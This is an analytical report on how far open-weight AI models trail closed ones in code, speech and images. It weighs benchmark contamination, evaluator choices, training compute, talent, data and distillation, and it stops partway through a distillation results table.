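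The size of the extra gap also depends on which closed model is compared. Differences in percentage points can mislead when one test is easier than the other, so it helps to compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, the private test. Opus 4.8's odds were 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests. These ratios are only a rough guide, since CAISI's scores are shares of test cases passed. By this measure, GLM-5.2 fell further behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, but no further behind Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 may simply be unusually good at translating programs.

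DeepSWE is better evidence about contamination because its answers have never been public and it covers similar work to SWE-bench. GLM-5.2 was only about 5 points behind Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 24 points behind on DeepSWE, so familiar tests do seem to overstate its ability. Leaked answers can't easily explain K3's small gap on DeepSWE.

A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble Terminal-Bench without using any of its problems. The model then acquires a real skill, but perhaps a narrow one. K3.1 Pro's results fit this pattern. It gained 54 points over K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only 2 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and 5 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test in a similar format, it scored 38% in Moonshot's own table, compared with 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra.

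K3's slowness could instead explain part of K3.1 Pro's improvement. Terminal-Bench 4.0 limits the resources a model may use, so K3, which was very slow, may have failed some tasks it could have solved with more time. Closed developers also train towards well-known kinds of task. Still, a gap of 25 to 30 points on a related test is a good reason not to judge K3.1 Pro by Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone.

The harness affects scores more than it affects the gap between open and closed models. CAISI measured 56.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, while Moonshot had reported 71.3%. CAISI says its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, harness and token limit. But it tested the closed models under the same conditions. K3's scores hardly depended on the harness. It scored 67.5% on DeepSWE in Moonshot's harness and 67.3% in a basic one,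 and on Moonshot's internal coding test it did slightly better in Anthropic's harness than in Moonshot's.

The harness could explain the PortBench gap only if it handicapped open models when they translate programs but hardly at all when they repair them. The token budget could have this effect, because rewriting a whole program takes a lot of output and a model that thinks at length would reach the limit sooner. Some open models do use many tokens, such as K3.1 Pro, which used 150 million on the Intelligence Index, while the median for comparable models was 87 million.

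The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was level with closed models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, but with one about eight months old on CAISI's benchmarks. CAISI's selection is fairer because CAISI committed to it in advance, while developers publish the results that make their models look good. CAISI's selection could still include subjects in which open models happen to be weak.

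### Is CAISI's estimate too large?

CAISI puts all its results on one scale, where each 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's. From such scores, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro lagged by about 8 months. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model that came out six months earlier. Epoch AI estimated a lag of only 4 months for all open models in the first five months of 2026.

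CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro gave equal weight to software engineering, cybersecurity, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Open models were nearly level with closed ones in mathematics and science, but far behind in cybersecurity and abstract visual puzzles. A company that wants a programming assistant has little reason to give those puzzles a fifth of the weight. The equal weighting makes the 8-month figure less useful as a guide to coding, but it doesn't affect the PortBench result.

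PortBench covers only one kind of programming, and outsiders cannot inspect its problems. CAISI is also not a neutral party. When it published its 2025 evaluation, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed "American AI dominates". Choosing the tests in advance and reproducing the developers' results protect well against bias in the scores, but the choice of what to test can still be biased.

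CAISI also turned off the closed models' outer safety systems when it measured their abilities. This is sensible for comparing capability, but it gives a longer lag than comparing what ordinary customers can use, mainly in cybersecurity, where those systems often intervene.

Open models compare better with closed ones in some tests on private code. The software company Superconductor tried K3 on its own product and reported in *Kimi K3 is the best open-weight model on our custom SWE-Bench* that the model matched Opus 4.8 at about a quarter of the cost. Latitude, another software company, gave six models a fault to fix without any tests to check their work. K3 succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, two versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded every time, and three Claude models succeeded between 3 and 5 times. The Claude models mostly understood the fault but rewrote too much of the program.

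These are small trials by companies with a particular kind of work, and the Latitude result rests on a single fault. All the models solved everything when they had tests to check against, so that part of the trial could not reveal a gap. But the trials show that a private test can favour an open model, and that the answer depends on which closed model a buyer would otherwise choose.

CAISI's figures may now be too large, mainly because both evaluations predate the release of K3's weights. K3 scored about 21 points higher than GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity, so it does not show whether K3 made similar progress on PortBench. Closed models have also improved since CAISI's evaluations. Most of the evidence fits a lag of around three months for familiar kinds of coding and six months or more for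 unfamiliar ones, though the second figure is much less certain.

### Cost, speed and second attempts

The share of tasks a model solves in one attempt does not reflect price. In *Kimi K3 vs Claude Fable 5 on DeepSWE* (2026), Together AI, which sells access to open models, analysed 452 attempts by each model. K3 solved 68.5% of tasks in one attempt, and Fable 5 solved 69.9%. An attempt cost $4.65 with K3 and $13.41 with Fable 5. Two attempts with K3 therefore cost less than one with Fable 5, and at least one of the two succeeded on 82% of tasks.

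The second attempt is only useful if someone can tell which result is right. DeepSWE has hidden tests that decide this, but a programmer may not have such tests. A company with thorough tests could run K3 twice and keep whichever version passes. Otherwise, someone has to read both versions, and that person's time may cost far more than the roughly $4 the company saves by not using Fable 5.

Reliability matters more in that situation, and the closed models were more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61 of the 113 tasks in all four attempts, Fable 5 solved 58, and K3 solved 45. K2.6 was also inconsistent on SWE-bench Pro, where it solved 54 tasks at least once but only 32 in all three attempts.

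K3 was also slow. Together AI measured a median of 66 minutes per attempt, compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 took twice as long as Opus 4.8 on Superconductor's code, and 98 seconds on Latitude's harder faults, where the closed models took 10 to 20. Faster hosting can reduce the delay, and Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that it says runs two to three times as fast, at twice the price. The wait hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, but a programmer waiting for each answer may prefer the closed model even if both would produce the same code.

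## How much of the gap do compute and talent explain?

Compute, the amount of calculation a developer can pay for, does not explain why open models lag further behind in speech and images, where training is cheaper, than in code. A strong speech model can cost about a thousand dollars to train, while a strong coding model costs millions. Yet in 2026 the best open models trailed the frontier by nine or ten months in speech and about ten in images, but by only about three months on familiar kinds of coding. Compute does limit how many developers can compete in code, and it probably helps closed developers find new methods first.

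### What training costs

Most AI models are trained on graphics processors (GPUs), and developers who disclose how much computing they used usually report it in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. *Z-Image* (2025) reports that Alibaba used 314,000 GPU-hours to train its small image generator of that name, which would cost $628,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Training on small pictures took 47% of those hours, a stage that added larger pictures and editing took 45%, and the final tuning took 8%.

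For language models, outsiders usually estimate the number of arithmetic operations with a rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

Training a model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the predecessor of Kimi K3, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining, the long first phase of training, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Published estimates differ in which stages of training they count, as *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, warns.

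| Model | Domain | Parameters | GPU-hours | Cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokoro v1.0 | Speech | 82 million | 1,000 | $1,000 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Images | about 1 billion | 150,000 | $600,000 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Z-Image | Images | 6 billion | 314,000 | $628,000 | 3 × 10^23 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Images | 32 billion | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language and code | 671 billion, 37 billion active | about 2.8 million for the base model | $5.9 million | 4 × 10^24 |
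| Kimi K2 | Language and code | 1 trillion, 32 billion active | – | – | 3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | Language and code | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active | – | – | 10^25 or more |

The hours for Kokoro and Stable Diffusion come from their model cards, the descriptions that accompany the weights. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, put Stable Diffusion's cost at $600,000. The operations for the three smallest models were calculated assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. DeepSeek-R1's cost combines a reported $5.6 million for its base model, V3 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), with about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into a reasoning model (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026).

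The figure for Kimi K3 is the least certain because it assumes that Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, and the company may well have used more. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters at launch, about half the number that Moonshot later published, and that error alone would have halved the estimate of compute.

All these costs cover the final training and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Z-Image also relies on a separate language model to expand users' prompts, and its developer did not count the cost of training that model. SiliconANGLE compares V3's $5.6 million with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend to develop and train their models. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because V3's figure is for one training run and the other figures include much more.

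### Is the gap smallest where training is cheapest?

Speech and images fit the idea that the gap is smaller where training is cheaper. In the summer of 2026, voters would have chosen the best closed voice model over the best open one 65% of the time, and in September they would have chosen the best closed image model 72% of the time. Code breaks the pattern. In April, an open model would have won 45% of votes on website building against the leading closed model, and in July Kimi K3 came within about 5 points of the leader on DeepSWE.

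Model size is also a poor guide to performance within the two cheaper domains. In speech, the tiny Kokoro beat the much larger Qwen3-TTS. In the image arena, Z-Image Turbo, with 6 billion parameters, scored 941, which was 53 points more than the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image and within 3 points of the 80-billion-parameter HunyuanImage 3.0.

In code, the largest open model, Kimi K3, has also been the best. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July, against 51.1 for the next open model, GLM-5.2. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, less than half as many as K3. So compute seems to affect how an open developer ranks against its open rivals.

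Cheap training does not guarantee a small gap, partly because closed companies can train cheaply too. A firm that sells only speech models also has a strong motive to keep its best one closed, because it has little else to sell. Resemble AI, Fish Audio and Mistral have all held back better speech models than the ones they released. Moonshot and Z.ai, by contrast, have released the weights of their strongest language models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the gap in language models depends heavily on which companies choose to be open. Baidu began releasing weights after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, while Meta moved away from open releases and then said it would eventually open some of its newer models.

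The cost of competing in image generation may also have risen. A few hundred thousand dollars can still train a good diffusion model, but OpenAI's jump in March 2025 came from building image generation into GPT-4o, a general model that probably cost far more than Z-Image. If the best images now require one of the best language models, image generation has become nearly as expensive as code. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the gap tripled at that point. However, Alibaba and Tencent also have large language models, and their image models still trail, so the cost of the underlying model cannot be the whole explanation.

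Cheap training lets more people compete. A single developer, known online as hexgrad, made the speech model Kokoro, which scored within 47 points of the leading closed model in January 2025. No single developer has done anything similar in code since models moved from writing short functions to repairing whole programs.

### Can a laboratory with a tenth of the compute keep up?

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how much compute and talent explain the gap for Chinese companies and open developers, two groups that largely overlap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI outspent them by an even wider margin.

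A company with less compute can try to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI argues that this closes the gap only if efficiency gains help that company much more than they help a competitor with more compute. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold difference between them remains.

Having less compute does not clearly help a company invent better methods. A shortage may encourage bold ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several important ones. A company with huge training runs also has more to lose from a risky design. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and AI laboratories spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, the laws that relate performance to scale, and reasoning models.

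Copying is cheaper than inventing, but both open and closed developers can do it. An open developer can learn from a closed rival's announcement, and the rival can read the open developer's papers and inspect its weights. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training, which suggests that copying has not eliminated most of their research costs. Epoch AI also cites an economics finding that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms in its field raise their research spending by 10%, but it concedes that the figure does not translate directly into compute.

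A third method, training on a stronger model's outputs, is credited with the largest effect, but Epoch AI guesses that the saving is severalfold and less than tenfold. It concludes that poorer laboratories probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though a breakthrough like reasoning models could change that.

The spending figures and the division between experiments and final training are estimates from data. The claim that innovation favours the rich is an inference from a few famous cases, and Epoch AI says its evidence is limited. The measurements also fit the question imperfectly. The comparison leaves out Moonshot, which has since produced the best open models. If the totals include chips used to answer customers' requests, they overstate the difference in research compute, because Anthropic has far more customers than MiniMax or Zhipu.

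Since April, open developers have done better than a tenfold disadvantage would suggest. In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded shortly after K3 was announced, Lambert and Brand say they had expected rising costs to widen the gap, but it seemed to be narrowing. They suggest several reasons. Chinese laboratories may get more from each dollar, partly because salaries are lower. The laboratories have obtained more chips by smuggling or by using data centres abroad, and they increasingly use Chinese chips. With fewer users to serve, they can also spend a larger share of their compute on training. An engineer at Moonshot added that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier.

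Nobody outside these companies can measure how much each factor contributes, and Lambert and Brand present their views as impressions. By December, new closed releases had put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 index points behind again. That is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation that the gap would not narrow much over the next two or three years. It also shows that a lab short of compute can still stay within a few months of the frontier.

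The shortage has affected Moonshot's customers more visibly than its scores. *KIMI之殇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that when K3.1 Pro came out, some subscribers to a 199-yuan monthly plan complained that a few complex tasks used up most of their allowance. One developer compared two 699-yuan subscriptions and found that the old plan had allowed about 1.94 times as much use as the new one. Moonshot had to divide its chips between research and serving customers. These limits may matter to a business choosing between open and closed models, although anyone with enough hardware can run the downloaded weights without a quota.

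### Who gains from better algorithms?

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as algorithmic progress, as well as better methods. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress rather than raw compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

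On the rough figures above, Kimi K3's pretraining used perhaps a tenth of that ceiling. Many Claude models were also well below the ceiling, so the gap in training compute between K3 and some of its closed competitors may be much smaller than the gap in total spending.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the ceiling includes post-training, the stages after pretraining. The ceiling does not cover every Claude model, however. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that it applies only to "most" of them, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had inferred from the price of Mythos that it was about five times as large as earlier models. Price is weak evidence of size, since a company can charge more for a better model of any size, but the best closed models may well be the ones that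 depend most on compute.

Kaplan's data also show how much a model can improve after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than the reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning can also use a great deal of compute, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from ideas rather than compute.

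Open developers can take the same route. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, with no new pretraining. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that heavier post-training raised the model's Intelligence Index score from about 44 to 55. The gains were uneven. ProgramBench requires a model to rebuild a whole program. PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 31.5% on it, against 65.0% for a closed model.

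A simple calculation shows how algorithmic progress helps a follower. Suppose the leader has r times as much compute, and the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. If the follower knows the same methods, the time it needs to reach the leader's current ability is

t = log r / log g

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives threefold a year as the standard estimate of algorithmic progress for 2012–2023. For 2023–2025 it finds 16- to 60-fold a year, a range that also counts post-training. Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold a year. These rates imply very different delays for a follower trying to catch up with a tenth of the compute.

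| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Standard estimate for 2012–2023 | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 15 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 7 months |

Most estimates of the lag in language models are between three and ten months. A tenfold compute disadvantage is consistent with that range only at the fastest rates, and even those are too slow for a three-month lag. Either the real difference in training compute is less than tenfold, or followers save compute in other ways, such as training on a stronger model's outputs. The calculation also assumes that the follower's budget stays fixed, although open developers have been buying more compute.

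The fast rates also need caution. MIRI drew its line through the models that reached each ability with the least training compute. If some of those models learned from stronger ones or trained heavily for the tests, the line includes those advantages too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even the familiar threefold figure combines unrelated things, because the studies that agree on it measured different kinds of efficiency.

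Some algorithmic progress helps the leader more, because many improvements do little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Splitting a model into specialised parts might save 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A company that can afford the larger run gets more from the same published idea. It can also discover that the idea works, which a company limited to small experiments might never do.

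Kimi K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. It also used 3.3 times as many parameters for each token, which took more compute. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on no more text than K2, the extra compute accounted for slightly more than half of the combined eightfold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Kaplan's statement that algorithms dominated is about Claude and may not hold for a company that is still making its models larger.

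Closed developers may also be improving their methods faster in private. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) studied how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen code from the company's own software. Their measured error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Radar Digital notes that measured capabilities did not accelerate to match. If new methods caused the change, open developers have to discover them independently or wait for them to spread.

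AI itself could become another advantage of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, and open developers can use strong coding models too. But a company with a better unreleased model can use it before anyone else. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and automating research would make it more important, because each additional automated researcher needs chips to run on.

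### Pay, and where researchers go

Closed companies can pay more for people as well as chips. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of the reason.

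Salaries measure skill only indirectly, though. DeepSeek can hire about two junior researchers for the salary of one in San Francisco. If its researchers are equally good, lower pay is an advantage for DeepSeek, which is roughly what Lambert and Brand mean by getting more from each dollar.

The clearest case of talent changing the gap is in images. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Patrick Esser and Dominik Lorenz wrote the 2021 paper on latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, with a fifth researcher. All four later worked at Stability AI, then left and helped found Black Forest Labs. Its FLUX.1 [dev] scored 164 points more than Stable Diffusion XL, Stability's leading open model of the year before. Stability kept its existing models and code but lost its lead in open image generation. The founders' expertise evidently mattered a lot, but FLUX.1 was also a newer and much larger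 model, so the 164 points do not measure talent alone.

Their move also made the best work less open, because Stability had released the weights of its leading models, while Black Forest Labs withheld the weights of its own. The same people narrowed the gap for anyone who could use [dev], but they also created a new gap between [dev] and [pro].

In speech, researchers have moved from open projects to closed companies. James Betker developed Tortoise largely alone, on a home server with eight consumer graphics cards, and then joined OpenAI. Betker was first author of OpenAI's 2023 paper on the image generator DALL·E 3. Kyutai, which made Pocket TTS, drew founding researchers from Google and Meta, including Neil Zeghidour, who had worked on audio codecs at Google. In 2025 Zeghidour and several colleagues started Gradium, which sells voice models. Open projects can evidently train researchers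 for competing companies, or bring them to those companies' attention.

In code, a few good people are not enough to reach the frontier. Lambert and Brand describe the Chinese laboratories as groups of 200 to 300 researchers, mostly in their mid-twenties, who concentrate on making one model very good. New American developers have struggled despite having experienced staff. The first model from Thinking Machines, for example, had a trillion parameters and scored decently but was not near the frontier. Compute alone isn't enough either. Epoch AI thinks xAI's closed models Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for the compute that went into them.

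### How quickly ideas spread

Published methods can help people with very little money. Kokoro uses the design of StyleTTS 2, which was published as a paper with code. Alibaba's Z-Image team adapted the Stable Diffusion 3 paper's method for removing duplicate pictures. Closed developers also help open ones when they publish findings, even if they don't release the weights. The Z-Image team filtered AI-generated pictures out of its training data, following a finding that Google had published about Imagen 3, a closed model.

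Sometimes knowing that a system is possible is enough to help others build a similar one. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI showed o1, although OpenAI had explained little about how o1 worked. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1's took ten times as many. It also describes how a small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, although the team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute.

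Reproducing a result once is easier than keeping pace afterwards. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of seeing o1. Yet *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues from public scores that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did not until late 2025. It suggests that this is because the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic about a year later. Other explanations are possible, including help from coding agents. If the reinforcement learning explanation is right, even a rich company with excellent researchers can need a year to get the full benefit of an idea it already understands.

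Image generation may be a similar case, since open models took 14 months to pass GPT Image 1's score on the Artificial Analysis arena. That was more than three times the delay between o1 and R1, even though a good image model can cost a tenth as much to train as R1. One difference is that DeepSeek could add reasoning to a strong base model it already had, while a developer of diffusion models might have had to change the whole design.

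Even an open developer that understood a new method immediately would need time to use it. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for a new training run, and the frontier keeps moving during that time. Kimi K3's lag on DeepSWE was at least 12 weeks, so in that kind of coding Moonshot may already be close to the shortest possible delay for a developer that waits for a breakthrough and then trains a new model. A developer could shorten the delay by starting before the breakthrough, or by improving an existing model as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

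## How much of the gap comes from data?

Both open and closed developers can collect enormous quantities of recordings, pictures and code from the internet. Closed developers have more of the material that someone had to make or record for the purpose, such as studio speech, practice tasks for coding models and logs of programmers at work. Open developers make up part of the difference by training on closed models' outputs. Nobody has measured how many months this saves them, and researchers disagree about whether it is the main reason open models keep up.

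### Audiobooks, web recordings and studio speech

Much open speech research has relied on LibriVox, whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. LibriTTS, a 2019 collection made from these audiobooks, has 585 hours of speech by 2,456 readers. The rights are clear and the transcripts are good, but most of the speech is steady narration, so a model learns little from it about how people sound when they argue, joke or hesitate.

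Emilia, from 2024, covers more kinds of speech. It draws on talk shows, interviews, podcasts and other recordings from the web. Software stripped out music, separated the speakers, transcribed the words and discarded poor clips, leaving about 101,000 hours in six languages. The first version allowed only non-commercial use. The open model F5-TTS was trained on it and its weights have the same restriction, so the data's licence limited what a business could do with the model. A later version added more than 100,000 hours under a permissive licence.

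A company that sells voices can instead pay actors to record in a studio, where it can ask for the same line whispered, shouted or broken by laughter, and it has the exact script. Closed companies publish little about their recordings, so outsiders cannot compare the collections directly. Results from open models suggest that the number of hours of training audio matters less than one might expect. Fish Audio reports training S2 Pro on more than 10 million hours, about 100 times as much as Emilia's first version. Kokoro's developer used a few hundred hours, yet the model scored only 68 points lower than S2 Pro in the arena.

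### Pictures and their captions

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, made Stable Diffusion possible. It lists 5.85 billion links to web images, each with the text that described it on its page. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse through the links, and LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion links, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations.

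The withdrawal did not visibly hold open models back. Within eight months, FLUX.1 had closed most of the gap in the image arena. Developers may have kept copies of the data or collected their own images. Black Forest Labs, which developed FLUX.1, has not published its training data.

Captions from the web were a more serious weakness. The text beside a photograph may be a product code or a joke, which teaches a model little about what the picture shows. For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI trained a separate model to describe pictures in detail and used its captions for 95% of the training examples. DALL·E 3 followed prompts much more closely as a result. This advantage did not last long, because OpenAI published the method and within months Stability AI did something similar for Stable Diffusion 3, using an open captioning model for half of its captions.

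A shortage of pictures is unlikely to explain a ten-month lag, because billions of web pictures are free and the open models nearest the frontier come from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which can afford licences. Some closed developers do license pictures or use their own. In 2023 the stock-photo company Shutterstock agreed to supply OpenAI with training data for six years, and Adobe trained its Firefly models largely on its own stock library. Open developers can do the same if they own a library or find a partner that does. In 2025 the stock-image company Freepik and the hosting company Fal released the weights of F Lite, which they had trained on about 80 million licensed pictures.

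### Code, tests and records of use

Closed and open developers start from much the same public code, because programmers publish their work on GitHub, including the history of each change and the discussion that led to it. The Stack, a dataset from the project behind StarCoder, collects public code with licences that allow reuse. Its second version, from 2024, contains 67.5 terabytes in more than 600 programming languages.

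Many public projects also include tests, which researchers can use to create training tasks for models. SWE-smith, a 2025 project, created 50,000 repair tasks from 128 public Python projects by planting faults that made existing tests fail. Each task needs an environment, meaning a working copy of the program with its tests and the tools a programmer would use. Researchers can then train models on the tasks through reinforcement learning.

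Good training environments for harder tasks are expensive, because someone has to invent problems that current models fail and write tests that models can't pass by cheating. In 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments in a year. Lambert and Brand visited Chinese labs in April 2026 and were surprised at how little outside data the labs seemed to use. By July they were hearing about new Chinese suppliers and about labs that wanted to buy. Brand suggests that open developers may get the same environments later at a discount, but warns that the labs may not have told the two visitors everything.

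Records of how people use a model are harder to buy. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, rewrites it or gives up, the company that runs the model learns what worked. Cursor, which sells a coding editor, explained in 2025 how it retrained its suggestion model on such reactions. The model handled over 400 million requests a day at the time. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked individual subscribers whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions, though it excludes business customers by default.

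Releasing weights makes this disadvantage worse. Moonshot learns from people who use its own service, but it may receive no data when someone runs Kimi K3 through another host or on their own machines. Yet the advantage of having more user data may be small overall. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observes that American closed laboratories have far more compute, purchased data and user data, but that these together have given them a surprisingly narrow lead.

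### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer first writes or collects a large set of questions and tasks. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, ideally with the reasoning and any commands the teacher ran. It then discards bad answers, for example by running the tests on each piece of code. Finally it trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time, by reducing

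L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the student's probability for each token given the ones before it. A token adds 2.3 to the sum if its probability is 10%, but only 0.22 if its probability is 80%.

In the original 2015 distillation method, according to Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, the student model learned to match all the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens. If the teacher gave one word a 70% probability and another 25%, the student also learned how close the second word came. Customers of closed services do not get enough of these probabilities, so a rival can train only on the finished text.

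The method used to distill a large model into a smaller one makes a large difference. In its 2025 report on Qwen3, Alibaba compared two ways to train an 8-billion-parameter model using its own larger models. Training on stored answers gave a score of 55% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The score rose to 74% when the smaller model then wrote its own attempts and the larger model supplied probabilities for every token. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached only 68% and took ten times as many GPU-hours. A company distilling its own model can use the better method in full, but a rival that sees only the model's text needs a workaround.

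### What it transfers in each domain

In code, the teacher model's most useful outputs are its reasoning traces (the steps it writes on the way to an answer) and complete sessions in which it reads files, runs commands and corrects mistakes. SWE-smith published sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and trained an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 5,000 of them. The trained model solved 40% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 62% Anthropic had reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a different harness.

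Open datasets built from closed models' outputs are well documented for reasoning too. In January 2025 the s1 project published 1,000 questions with reasoning by Google's Gemini. Training a Qwen model on them for 26 minutes on 16 chips made it markedly better at competition mathematics. Google soon hid Gemini's reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. The s1 team then replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's and got better results, so losing access to the closed model's reasoning hardly mattered. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a similar dataset from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained a Qwen model on 10,750 examples.

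For image models, a teacher model can supply captions or pictures. The ShareGPT4V project collected 100,000 detailed captions from OpenAI's GPT-4V and used them to train an open captioning model, which wrote over a million more. JourneyDB has about 4 million Midjourney pictures with their prompts. ShareGPT-4o-Image has 91,000 examples of image generation and editing by GPT-4o, and training an open model on them took only six hours on eight chips.

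But a finished picture shows little about how the teacher model planned it. A student model can copy the style of a GPT-4o poster without learning to check the facts or work out the layout. It may also copy the teacher's faults, which is one reason to filter out generated pictures, as the Z-Image team did. These limits could explain why open models took 14 months to pass GPT Image 1's arena score, even though anyone could buy its pictures.

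A closed speech model can produce clean recordings of any script, and the script serves as the transcript. Kokoro's model card lists synthetic audio from large providers' closed models among its training data. This is the clearest case of distillation narrowing a gap, since Kokoro almost caught up with the closed leader. The card does not give the share of synthetic audio, so its contribution to Kokoro's quality is unknown. LAION's EmoNet-Voice contains more than 4,500 hours of acted emotional speech from an OpenAI audio model, although LAION made it for training models that recognise emotion. A model trained on synthetic speech learns pronunciation, rhythm and a few voices, but it would probably need recordings of many real people to clone an unfamiliar voice well.

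### How large is the saving?

DeepSeek ran the best public test of distillation when it trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs. MATH is a mathematics test, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
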